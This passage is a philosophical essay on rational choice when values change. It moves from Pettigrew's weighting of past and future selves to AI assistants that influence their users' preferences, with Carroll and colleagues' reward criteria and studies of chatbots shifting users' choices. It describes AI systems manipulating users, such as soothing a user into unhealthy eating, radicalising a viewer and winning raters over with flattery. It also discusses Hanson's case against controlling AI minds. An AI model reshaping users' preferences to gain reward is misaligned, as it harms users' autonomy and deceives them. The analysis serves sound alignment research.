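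The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such events transformative experiences. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives the examples of becoming a parent, moving to a new country, falling in love and learning that one has a terminal illness, all of which can change a person's core values. These changes are a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, under which people should choose the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Calculating expected utility requires a set of values, but the theory doesn't specify which point in a person's life they should come from.

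### Three solutions that Pettigrew rejects

Pettigrew could deny that adopting a child would really change his values. He accepts this kind of explanation in small cases. Someone who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays should order chocolate for Friday, because they value a pleasant taste on both days. Pettigrew's brother once refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it.

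It is harder to find something that he would value equally before and after adopting. The best candidate is getting whatever he prefers at the time, so that we judge each moment of his life by his preferences at that moment. But this gives too little weight to the values he has now. If life as a parent would satisfy the values he would have as a parent better than a childless life would satisfy his current values, he would have to adopt, however much it changed him. By the same reasoning, Arneson would have to take the pill.

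Another solution is to ask which preferences he would prefer to have. Someone who enjoys reality television may wish they enjoyed Handel instead. A man may prefer a childless life but wish he were the kind of person who wanted children, in which case he should adopt. Pettigrew objects that these higher-order preferences often change along with the ordinary ones. A man who is now glad not to want children might be glad to want them once he became a parent, so he would still have to choose between two sets of higher-order preferences. Strohmaier's 2021 review of the book suggested that this solution deserved more than three pages, especially as higher-order utilities reappear in a later chapter. That seems fair, since people do consult such wishes, but a longer discussion would still have to deal with the fact that they can change.

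The remaining solution treats Pettigrew's values at any time as estimates of a single true measure of value, as in the example of Effie and the army. He agrees that there are some objective truths about value, such as that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but he objects that this solution needs far too many of them. There would have to be a fact about whether a life among books is better than a life in nature, and about exactly how much better.

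### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew proposes to treat himself as a group made up of his past, present and future selves, who have different values. He finds precedents for this idea in Hume and, on one contested reading, the Buddhist doctrine of *anattā*. His present self decides for the group and will soon pass that power on. It should score each option by a weighted average of the utilities that his selves give it, with weights that add up to one.

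Here is an example with invented figures, leaving out his past selves. His present self gives childlessness 6 and parenthood 3. If he adopts, his later self will give parenthood 9. If he doesn't, his later self will give childlessness 7. If the present self's weight is *w*, the later self's weight is 1 − *w*:

| | Present self | Later self | Weighted average | If *w* = 0.3 | If *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
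| Adopt | 3 | 9 | 9 − 6*w* | 7.2 | 6 |
| Stay childless | 6 | 7 | 7 − *w* | 6.7 | 6.5 |

Parenthood wins only if 9 − 6*w* is greater than 7 − *w*, which means that *w* must be below 0.4.

The threshold depends on how much he would gain by changing. In Pettigrew's own example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now rates the police at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more and rate the job at 10. If she chose conservation, she would still rate it at 5. She should join the police unless her present self's weight is above 5/7.

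The calculation leaves out what a father would think of the childless life he gave up, because each option is scored only by selves who would exist if he chose it. The rule would compare 9 with 7, as Bykvist's diagonal rule does, if the present self had no weight, and 3 with 6 if the present self had all the weight.

Another of Pettigrew's examples suggests why the present self should have some weight. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. Waiting three months would avoid this risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she will be glad she did not wait. Suppose she would rate life with either child at 10 once she had that child. Her later selves then give her no reason to wait, but her present self does, even if its weight is small.

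### Beliefs, values and the case for averaging

So far the example has assumed that he knows how he would change. Pettigrew handles uncertainty by multiplying the score for each possible future by the probability the present self gives it. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that adopting would change his values and a 25 per cent chance that he would go on rating parenthood at 3. With *w* at 0.3, adopting scores 0.75 × 7.2 + 0.25 × 3 = 6.15, below the 6.7 for staying childless. With these probabilities, adopting scores higher only if *w* is below about 0.14.

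Paul objects that people cannot know beforehand what a transformative experience will be worth to them. Pettigrew replies that they can treat their future values like anything else they are uncertain about, by giving each possibility a probability. The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks that the probabilities people use in decisions should amount to knowledge, but Pettigrew considers this standard too high.

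Pettigrew averages the selves' values but not their beliefs. All the selves want their beliefs to be true, so they can't complain if the present self uses its own beliefs after taking theirs into account. They could complain if it used only its own values, because he thinks values mostly don't aim at a shared truth.

This appeal to fairness is less helpful when the choice determines which later self will exist. If Pettigrew stays childless, the father he might have been never exists and cannot complain. The childless man is fairly happy with his life, as the father would have been with his. Pettigrew therefore can't decide which of them to become by asking what is fair to his later selves.

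Pettigrew also explains why he averages values rather than overall verdicts. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would rate the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and she is 75 per cent confident that it is the biography. Noni's tastes are the reverse, and she is 75 per cent confident that it is the drama. Each expects a utility of 1 from going, against 0 for staying at home, so they agree on going, but only because each expects the film that the other would hate. Whichever film it is, one of them will rate it at 3 and the other at −5, an average of −1.

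To prevent such agreements from distorting the result, he wants people to describe outcomes in enough detail to cover everything any of their selves cares about. The figure of 9 for parenthood therefore stands for more separate ratings than most people could list, and these may differ for a shy child and an outgoing one.

Pettigrew argues for using a weighted average on the grounds that any other group score is further from the selves' values than it needs to be. If the present self rates parenthood at 3 and the later parent rates it at 9, a group score of 10 is further from both ratings than 9 is. This argument rules out scores below 3 or above 9, but it doesn't help us choose among the scores in between.

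One might also object that his present preferences already include whatever weight he wants to give his later self, so averaging counts the later self twice. Pettigrew replies by distinguishing what a self values at a given time from the utilities it should use to make decisions. In the example, the 6 and the 3 are supposed to describe only what the present self values. The distinction is clear enough, but someone who has thought about adoption for ten years may find it hard to separate how he feels about being a parent from how he expects to feel.

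### Putting the selves on one scale

The threshold of 0.4 is meaningful only if the figures for the different selves are on the same scale. For a single self, Pettigrew measures the strength of desires by the risks the person is willing to take. Suppose the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 10. If the present self thinks a childless life is exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, he rates it at 6.

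This doesn't show how one self's scale relates to another's. If we assumed that the best outcome is equally good for every self, and the worst equally bad, a man could make a lemon ice cream more valuable to himself by imagining more terrible tortures, because the ice cream would then be further from the bottom of his scale. Harsanyi suggested comparing people's utilities by imagining oneself in each person's place. Paul denies that we can do this accurately for a future self as different as a parent, and Pettigrew doubts that he could.

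He also cannot start from outcomes that both selves value equally, because a father who comes to love his child will probably rate every complete life with the child higher than he used to, and every life without the child lower.

Pettigrew's solution is to compare changes in how much a person values outcomes. A father may be able to judge that he values parenthood more than he used to, by as much as the gap between two outcomes he used to rate at 2 and 8. If he used to rate parenthood at 3, it is now at 9 on his old scale. A second judgement of this kind about another outcome is enough to put his past and present ratings on the same scale.

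The man making the decision is not yet a father, so he cannot do this from memory as a father might. He has to guess what he would later judge, perhaps from what his friends tell him, and a small error can change the result. If the correct figure for the later parent is 8, adopting comes out ahead only if the present self's weight is below 0.25. If it is 7, adopting cannot come out ahead.

Without a shared scale, nobody could tell equal weights from unequal ones, because doubling the numbers assigned to the parent's utilities has the same effect on the comparison between the selves as doubling the parent's weight. Comparing changes solves this problem only as far as we can trust the father's judgements.

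Another problem is that the decision depends on how many selves we count. With one present and one later self, equal weights give the present self 0.5, so Pettigrew should stay childless. If we add a second later self, ten years further on, who agrees with the first, the present self gets only a third, so he should adopt. He suggests that a self might last for years, from one change of preferences to the next. This would keep the number at two, but then a self that lasts a month would count as much as one that lasts forty years. He does not require equal weights, so he can accept that they have no special status, but unequal weights also depend on the scale and the number of selves.

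### Weights for past and distant selves

Pettigrew finds almost no rational constraints on the weights, apart from requiring that they add up to one. He doesn't think rationality requires equal weights, because they could alienate people from their own decisions. But he describes several considerations that people can reasonably use when choosing weights, some of them closer to morality than to rationality.

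One of these gives some weight to past selves, which Brandt thought strange. Pettigrew doesn't rely on Brandt's deathbed example to show that it is strange, because he suspects that the frightened man in it still has his old values and is only tempted to act against them. He contrasts this man with Brenda, an atheist whom Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves so deeply that she converts. On the way home she is in a car accident, and on her deathbed she asks for a priest. Her request seems reasonable because her values really have changed.

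Pettigrew's own argument is based on gratitude. Roshni's grandmother put aside painting and country walks to give her a good education, and hoped that she would go to university. Roshni can reasonably take this hope into account after her grandmother's death. Similarly, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and now wants to study physics. She could not have got her university place without the evenings that her younger selves spent studying instead of seeing friends. He concludes that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices by their past selves must give some weight to what those selves wanted.

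However, Pettigrew counts something as a sacrifice only if the person neither expected nor intended to get a return on it. If Blandine studied so that she could support herself as a musician, she made an investment, and her present self owes her younger selves nothing. Many people who prepare for a career they later abandon are probably in this position. Parfit's Venice donor doesn't seem to owe his past selves anything for their payments either, since the money went to Venice, not to him.

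Pettigrew follows Parfit in giving more weight to future selves who are more closely connected to the present self, and he counts shared values among the connections. He uses this to explain why people prefer to have good things sooner. Uncertainty about survival explains only a little of this preference. Suppose someone would rather have one block of chocolate today than two in a week, and enjoys each extra block as much as the last. For uncertainty alone to explain this, they would have to think they had about a 50 per cent chance of dying within the week.

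Connectedness favours staying childless, because a father would share fewer values with the present self than a man who had stayed childless, and so should get less weight. If the father gets half the weight, adopting scores 6, while staying childless scores at least 6 whatever weights apply to that outcome. Pettigrew also sees a danger in giving present values too much weight, since people who could never rationally leave them behind would become parochial.

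### Does the rule help anyone decide?

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that a rule with so few constraints on its weights gives little practical guidance. In the book, Fernando expects to want to spend his pension on portraits of himself and his pets, not on his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should still commit part of the money to charity now, but the rule does not imply this until someone chooses the weights. Connectedness supports the commitment only because Fernando's charitable self happens to be his present one.

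Burri tests Pettigrew's view with the example of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity when she retires. Connectedness favours the portraits, though it seems reasonable for her to give more weight to her later, morally better values. Pettigrew can add this consideration to his list, which he never claimed was complete. But the more considerations he allows, the less the averaging contributes to the answer. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

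The rule turns a man's vague worry about whether to adopt into the question of whether his present self deserves more than 40 per cent of the weight. This may help if he already has a firm view about how much his future self should count. If he doesn't, he may be just as unsure about the weight as he was about adopting, and he could easily settle on whichever weight gives the answer he wanted.

### Exploitation

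Weights based on connectedness can also lead people into a series of choices that leaves them worse off. As Pettigrew explains, Arif Ahmed raised this objection against Parfit. Within the next hour, we lose many passing memories, such as that of having just scratched our nose. But between a year from now and an hour after that, we lose almost none. If we care about our future selves in proportion to these connections, we will treat two neighbouring times almost equally when both are far away, but strongly favour the earlier one when it is close.

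Suppose Alice will get 20 blocks of chocolate on Thursday and 20 on Friday, and has to eat them on the day she gets them. On Monday, a block on Friday is worth 0.9 of a block on Thursday to her, so she gives up 8 of Thursday's blocks for 10 more on Friday. By Wednesday, a block on Friday is worth only half a block on Thursday, so she gives up 12 of Friday's blocks for 7 more on Thursday. She ends up with 19 blocks on Thursday and 18 on Friday, fewer on each day than she had at the start.

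Ahmed concludes that such weights are irrational. He assumes that how much people discount a given delay should not depend on the date. Pettigrew rejects this assumption, because someone whose first child is born today will remember it vividly tomorrow, and so will be more closely connected to tomorrow's self than on an ordinary day. He accepts that people whose days are much alike can still be exploited, but denies that this makes them irrational. The exploitation requires only that a person prefers one outcome at one time and another later, and Pettigrew's rule often permits such reversals.

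This reply is convincing when people's values change, since anyone who changes their mind can lose money by doing so. Suppose a man gives his present self a weight of 0.3 at thirty-five and 0.5 at forty. He might pay a fee to apply to adopt and then another to withdraw, ending up childless and poorer, though neither choice need be irrational. The reply is less convincing for Alice, who likes chocolate just as much throughout. Her swaps leave her with less chocolate on both days, and Pettigrew's theory asks each self to decide on behalf of all of them. The theory should therefore count the result as a failure of the selves as a group, even if no single choice was irrational.

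She can avoid this loss without changing her weights. If she foresees on Monday what she will do on Wednesday, she can see that accepting the first swap will leave her with 19 blocks and 18, and refuse it. Pettigrew discusses this strategy, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice, as a partial solution to temptation. It protects only people who can predict how their preferences will change, and a man who has gone back and forth about adoption for ten years may be unable to do that.

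## An AI assistant whose user's preferences change

Someone deciding whether to adopt a child makes that choice himself, but an AI assistant that works for a person for years may have to decide which of that person's preferences to act on, and its own actions can change those preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant is now in much the same position as the Russian nobleman's wife.

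The wife, however, did nothing to make her husband fond of his estates. In a second version of the story, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than continually encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up truly satisfied, but the Alice who gave the first instruction would have been horrified. The assistant has slowly changed her preferences, as Arneson's pill would change his at once, and she never agreed to it.

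### A model in which preferences can change

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward at each step and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard model has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of functions, R_θ, one for each "cognitive state" θ that the user could be in. In their model, an action can change the user as well as the world, and T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in world state s and cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′ at the next step.

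Each R_θ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the user is in a different cognitive state. The model can thus represent what people now think of a life they would lead with other preferences, as the off-diagonal cells do in Bykvist's grid. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best by every R_θ that the user could come to have.

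The main example is Bob, to whom a system can show conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates a round without them 10 and a round with them −100. After seeing some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates a round with them 100 and a round without them −100. Both before and after this change, Bob wants the system to follow the view he has then, even at times when he holds the opposite one.

A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because the methods developers use to infer rewards from people's choices cannot reliably separate them. The model therefore treats learning a fact the same way as losing a taste for something. It also assumes that the designer knows every reward function the user could have and how each action would affect them, so any remaining difficulty does not come from ignorance of what users want.

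### Eight ways to score the same change

Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria that a designer could have a system maximise. Suppose Priya's assistant plans her evenings for ten weeks. If it leaves her tastes alone, every week scores 6, both by her initial preferences and by those she would have after a change. If it draws her into a new hobby, every week scores 1 by her initial preferences and 9 by her later ones. She still has her initial preferences in the first week.

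| Criterion | Preferences that count | Leave tastes alone | Change them | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has each week | 60 | 1 + 9 × 9 = 82 | Change |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | 60 | 90 | Change |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | 60 | 10 | Leaving alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the assistant | 60 | 10 | Leaving alone |
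| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has each week, with no influence on them allowed | 60 | Forbidden | Leaving alone |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one week ahead | 6 | 1 | Leaving alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | 60 | 10 or 90 | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | 60 by both | 10 by one, 90 by the other | Leaving alone |

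Real-time reward resembles Heathwood's proposal that people benefit from getting something only while they want it, as well as Bykvist's diagonal rule, which compares 6 with 9. By the third week, total reward is higher with the change (1 + 9 + 9 = 19) than without it (18). Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if it would raise the user's long-run average reward above any level possible without it.

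In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a user would rate inaction 5 and influence 0 before their preferences change, and 25 and 20 afterwards. The user prefers inaction both times, but a system maximising real-time reward would choose influence, because influence earns 20 a round after the change and inaction earns 5 a round without it. Nora's choice about emigrating had the same structure, and there Bykvist was willing to overrule what both of her possible selves preferred. Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect a judgement on which all the user's selves agree. These positions are compatible, because a life abroad could be better for Nora even if no one else is entitled to send her there.

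Final reward, one of the rules that Brandt rejected, counts only a person's last judgement. The system therefore does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if there is only one round.

Initial reward avoids this, and Carroll and colleagues compare it to Parfit's Present-aim Theory. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep him one, and if he loses the belief, it will lead him back to it. They call this "reward lock-in". The criterion also doesn't always prevent influence. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that scores everything by that ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

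Natural shifts reward lets the system take account of changes that would have happened anyway, such as those that come with age. It is close to the view that choice-dependent desires don't count, and it gives the system no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. It also fails to protect Derek, because without the system he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. Constrained real-time reward does protect him, but in most of the examples it permits only inaction. Taken literally, it would forbid recommending a novel that changed Priya's taste in fiction.

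A myopic system can still do harm. Misleading headlines get more clicks today but make readers distrust the site later, and only a system that looks ahead can take that distrust into account. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by how long it expected the viewer to keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if such a system's predictions are accurate enough, repeatedly retraining it on its own results should make it plan for the long term.

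Privileged reward covers proposals like Harsanyi's, which count only the preferences a person would have if informed and rational. The designer has to decide which preferences those are. If they include Derek's ambition, the system will still make him miserable.

ParetoUD ("Pareto-unambiguous desirability") is their own proposal. It permits only conduct that is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the user could reach. It also rules out any permitted option if another is better by at least one of those sets and no worse by the others. The philosophical precedent is Pettigrew's 2022 condition for nudges, that people should agree both before and after a nudge that it was good for them. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves think that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either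 career. But such agreement is rare. The assistant would have to leave Priya's tastes alone even if changing them scored 5.9 by her initial preferences and 900 by her later ones. Preferences that she is very unlikely to reach can also rule out anything except inaction.

Pettigrew's own weighting rule is not among the eight. It would favour changing Priya's tastes if the weight *w* of her present self were below 3/8, because 9 − 8*w* would then be greater than 6.

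These results are the same whether her new hobby is online betting or the piano. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Diana, who is tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercise, though once energised she would want it to. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a criterion that uses only the scores has to treat them alike. A designer who wants to distinguish them needs to know something else, such as how the change comes about or whether the new activity is worth wanting. Rejecting Arneson's pill while approving of school required the same information.

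### What common training methods reward

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use some of these criteria without meaning to. Recommender systems that learn from clicks by reinforcement learning approximate real-time reward, because a click reflects what the user wants at the time. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. This method resembles final reward if we treat each word as a step, because people compare the answers in hindsight, and myopic reward if we treat the whole answer as one step. Either way, the system can be rewarded for winning readers over with flattery or false confidence, or by hiding information. A developer who learned a user's preferences once and then trained a system on long simulated conversations would be using something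 like initial reward. A therapy chatbot trained this way might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user would otherwise have come to question.

These matches are approximate and assume, among other things, that the system can detect a person's state of mind and that its training covers enough kinds of people. The raters who compare answers are often not the eventual users, and in that case the system has a direct incentive to influence the raters. Where the assumptions fail, the learned scores mix the judgements of many people in many moods, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that this mixture would happen to strike the right balance.

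They conclude that each of the eight criteria either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful, and that there may be no definitive answer. But they point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. The criteria may also work better for narrow tasks than in general. For example, initial reward is a reasonable choice for a system that books one train journey, because the traveller's preferences are unlikely to change much before the train leaves.

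### Informed preferences and the good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also accept that a system can sensibly maximise a learned score in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. For an assistant that helps someone with everything over many years, they consider the more ambitious target of what that person would want if they knew more or had thought harder. This works if a person's preferences change because they learn something, as Leo's do when he finds out that the water is cold.

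They argue that it does not work for genuine value change, which can come from drift, a deliberate decision or a transformation in someone's life. The new preferences are then no more informed or rational than the old ones. An assistant that follows the person's current preferences may shift them in undesirable ways. If it instead combines those of the person's past, present and future selves, someone has to choose the weights, and the calculation ignores the practical unity that makes those selves one person.

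Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences as the target with the ideal of a good assistant, using standards that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed on. This works well for Alice's second story. Most people would condemn a human assistant who talked an employer out of well-founded worries to make the employer easier to please, and they could do so without deciding whether Alice's earlier or later preferences are the right ones. The proposal is less helpful in the first story, where she changes her mind unaided. Some people think a good assistant would remind her of her instruction and then order the food, while others think it would refuse. The negotiators would have to settle that disagreement, so they would again face the question of whose preferences count.

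### Measuring the shift

Researchers have since begun to measure how far AI systems change what their users want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a trial with OpenAI in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. Before and after the trial, the 981 people in the final sample said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with, and separately whether they would choose a human:

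| Topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Because participants were randomly assigned to conversation topics, the difference between the groups is good evidence that personal conversations caused much of the shift. The size of the effect is less certain, since some of the 2,539 people who enrolled did not keep up the daily chats, and those who did may have been the ones who liked them. Participants also only reported what they would do, so the answers don't show whom they actually turned to.

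In two laboratory experiments, Shi and colleagues assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Of those who talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger. The effect also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human.

Part of this looks like learning. After the chat, people rated the AI as more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. Those who had first asked for a human now rated its emotional support as highly as those who chose the AI had rated it before the chat. If their new ratings were accurate, their earlier and later preferences don't conflict, just as Leo's don't. But five minutes of sympathy from a chatbot may be a poor guide to how it compares with a friend over several years. In the month-long trial, people were more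 likely to end up preferring an AI if ChatGPT had more often validated their feelings or expressed affection. This is only a correlation, but a developer who rewards a system for pleasing its users may well encourage the same behaviour.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it, whichever version they used. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found this effect in a three-week study. These are modest changes in what people want from conversation, much smaller than the nobleman's loss of his ideals.

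Someone who gives different answers a month apart may not have changed their preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticises the assumption that people's moral preferences are a stable target for AI systems, and notes that only data collected over time can reveal whether and how they change. An assistant that confuses noise with real change will either follow its user's passing moods or hold the user to views they have given up.

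### Limits instead of a single score

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the model of changing rewards but find ParetoUD too conservative, since doing nothing always satisfies it. They think that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences and that the aim should be to govern how. Their system would maximise an estimate of the user's well-being within five limits:

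- It should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person should endorse the result when looking back on it.
- It should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The rule about beliefs might have protected Alice, if soothing her worries left her with a false picture of her health. The rule about endorsement would not have protected her, because it uses the preferences she has at the end, just as final reward does. Priya would also endorse whatever new hobby she ended up with, so her protection has to come mainly from the limit on influence.

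Kanwal and Tran define that limit by comparing the user's preferences with a baseline, which is how those preferences would have developed under some other policy. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a cap δ. They intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline at any moment, so it would also block a slow change that eventually exceeded δ.

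The choice of baseline matters more. Suppose the new hobby moves Priya's tastes by 0.5 on some scale from the second week on. With no intervention as the baseline, the sum is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, which exceeds a budget of 3, so the assistant may not go ahead. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If a piano teacher would have moved her tastes by 0.4, the sum falls to 0.9 and the assistant may go ahead. A human bookmaker would not be a reasonable baseline for betting. The rule can therefore distinguish the piano from betting, but only because the designer has already decided which influences are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their limits reflect normative choices and are not uniquely correct.

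Tests of existing assistants also depend on such choices. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies real-world chatbot use, has a category for cases where an AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect the user's "authentic values". For example, the AI might give a confident moral verdict that the user adopts without thinking it through. To apply the category, a judge needs some idea of which values are authentic, much as a designer who uses privileged reward has to pick the correct preferences.

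*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, relies on what users say they value. An assistant loses five points for pressing a user to abandon a stated value, and three for subtler steering, such as raising counterarguments the user did not ask for. This scoring would discourage an assistant from talking people out of their convictions, but it also penalises honest objections that some users might later be glad to have heard. It gives less guidance about Alice's request for fast food, because she has stated two conflicting wishes at different times and the assistant cannot act on both.

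## A society whose values change under advanced AI: is the change a loss?

Priya herself lives with whatever the assistant does to her tastes. But when a society's values change over several generations, most of the people who live with the result never held the old values. Value drift is change in a person's or a society's values over time, whether or not anyone chose it or reasoned towards it. Some people expect advanced AI to cause much more of it, and they disagree about whether that would be a loss.

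### Different people

Some reasons for giving weight to a person's later preferences do not apply to a society. Brink thought that prudence can require people to make sacrifices because they themselves benefit later. A devout woman whose great-grandchildren happily abandon her religion gets no such benefit.

It is also less clear that she loses anything. On the Success Theory, which counts only desires about a person's own life, the end of her religion makes her life go worse only if she had worked for its survival. Someone who calls the change a loss may therefore have to say that the outcome is worse, but not worse for her.

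A society can lose a preference without anyone changing their mind, when the people who have it die and their successors don't share it. The devout woman never abandons her faith. If desires about other people's lives count at all, Asker's principle implies that frustrating her wish harms her, but it does not imply that frustrating the former poet's wish harms the poet.

The change can also affect which people exist later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder to another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. Carlsmith points out that diverting the boulder does not brainwash Sally, since she has no values to alter. Arneson's pill, by contrast, would remove desires he already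 has.

Real changes usually mix the two. Parents who raise a child in their religion influence someone who already exists, while an engineer who chooses an AI system's goals before building it is more like the person who diverts the boulder. Over several generations, any large change in how people live also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the possible futures contain mostly different people. People living in one future therefore have little basis for complaining that another would have been better for them, since most of them would not have existed in it.

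### Hanson on drift and descendants

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, thinks that people who fear the values of future AI mostly fear the future in general. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases Hanson's debates on this with the AI researcher Katja Grace and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Hanson says people from the ancient world would be dismayed that we no longer worship their gods, honour family lineages or defer to our elders, and that we care more about romance and less about duty to the family.

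On Hanson's account, values changed as circumstances did, when foragers became farmers and again when farmers became rich, and cultures whose values suited the new circumstances spread. He thinks argument had little to do with these changes. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a supporting example in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought's *Better Futures* series. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US federal government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president reported a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

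Hanson's more unusual claim is that AIs will be "literally our descendants". In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he uses "genes" to mean whatever in people codes for their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that developers are giving AI systems our tendencies to value things like friendship, music, law and liberty, and that these systems will pass those tendencies on when they help build better ones. So, in his view, people who fight AIs because they are strange are fighting their own descendants.

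He compares them to someone who wants to stop anyone from leaving Earth because people in space will eventually outnumber people on Earth and may kill them. He says that before anyone lives in space, everybody's descendants might go there, so it makes no evolutionary sense to take Earth's side.

Hanson also appeals to natural selection, which he says does not favour preferring one's own generation over later ones. This gives no reason to someone who does not care what natural selection favours. The claim about inheritance matters more, and is empirical. When Hanson told Grace that ChatGPT cares about *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* because we made it care, she replied that it can briefly pretend to care.

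Grace holds that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. She would not mind coming to enjoy different foods, but she wants to go on having food she enjoys. Hanson asks how general such a value has to be. Someone may not mind losing a particular song as long as hip hop survives, or losing hip hop as long as music survives, or even losing music as long as people enjoy something equally complex and skilful. He knows of no principle for deciding where to stop. This makes it hard to draw up a list of values to protect, but it does not show that nothing on the list matters. Grace could be unsure whether she minds the end of music and still be sure that she minds the end of all enjoyment.

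In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson also judges some cultural changes to be harmful. He argues that the dominant world culture is drifting into dysfunction because there is too little competition between cultures to weed out such changes. He expects the world's population to fall within decades, innovation to stall, and small groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, to eventually take over. He thinks large populations of competing digital minds could restart what he calls healthy cultural evolution, as long as humans leave them as free to change their culture as each human generation has been. He says that controlling them to prevent such change looks a lot like slavery.

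His standard is whether a culture survives and spreads, but many people would not accept that as a measure of how good the culture is. A reader commenting on the post imagined showing the modern world to a hunter-gatherer, who would find much of it incomprehensible but would recognise families, love and beauty. The hunter-gatherer would find nothing to care about in a future of pristine, empty houses kept by machines that wanted only to clean, however well the machines spread.

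### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith thinks Hanson's argument needs two claims, that AIs will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people assume. He thinks Hanson doesn't argue enough for the first. Training AIs to fit into a human economy does not guarantee that they will have human-like values, and laws that protect people from violence may stop working if AIs have most of the hard power. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion* quotes a reply to Hanson that human generations have differed in their values but have not usually had both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors.

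Carlsmith takes the second claim more seriously. Even without AI, human values might drift until our descendants' world was worthless by our standards. If so, he says, and if we care whether the future has value, we should try to exert more control over it. We can do this without fixing today's opinions in place, by leaving room for changes we would endorse on reflection.

He is uncomfortable with this conclusion, and thinks Hanson is right to find something troubling in the wish to control what later people value. His answer to Hanson is good, but it depends on treating the drift in values as a misfortune. People who would be content with whatever their descendants came to value have no reason to seek control.

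### Garfinkel on farming

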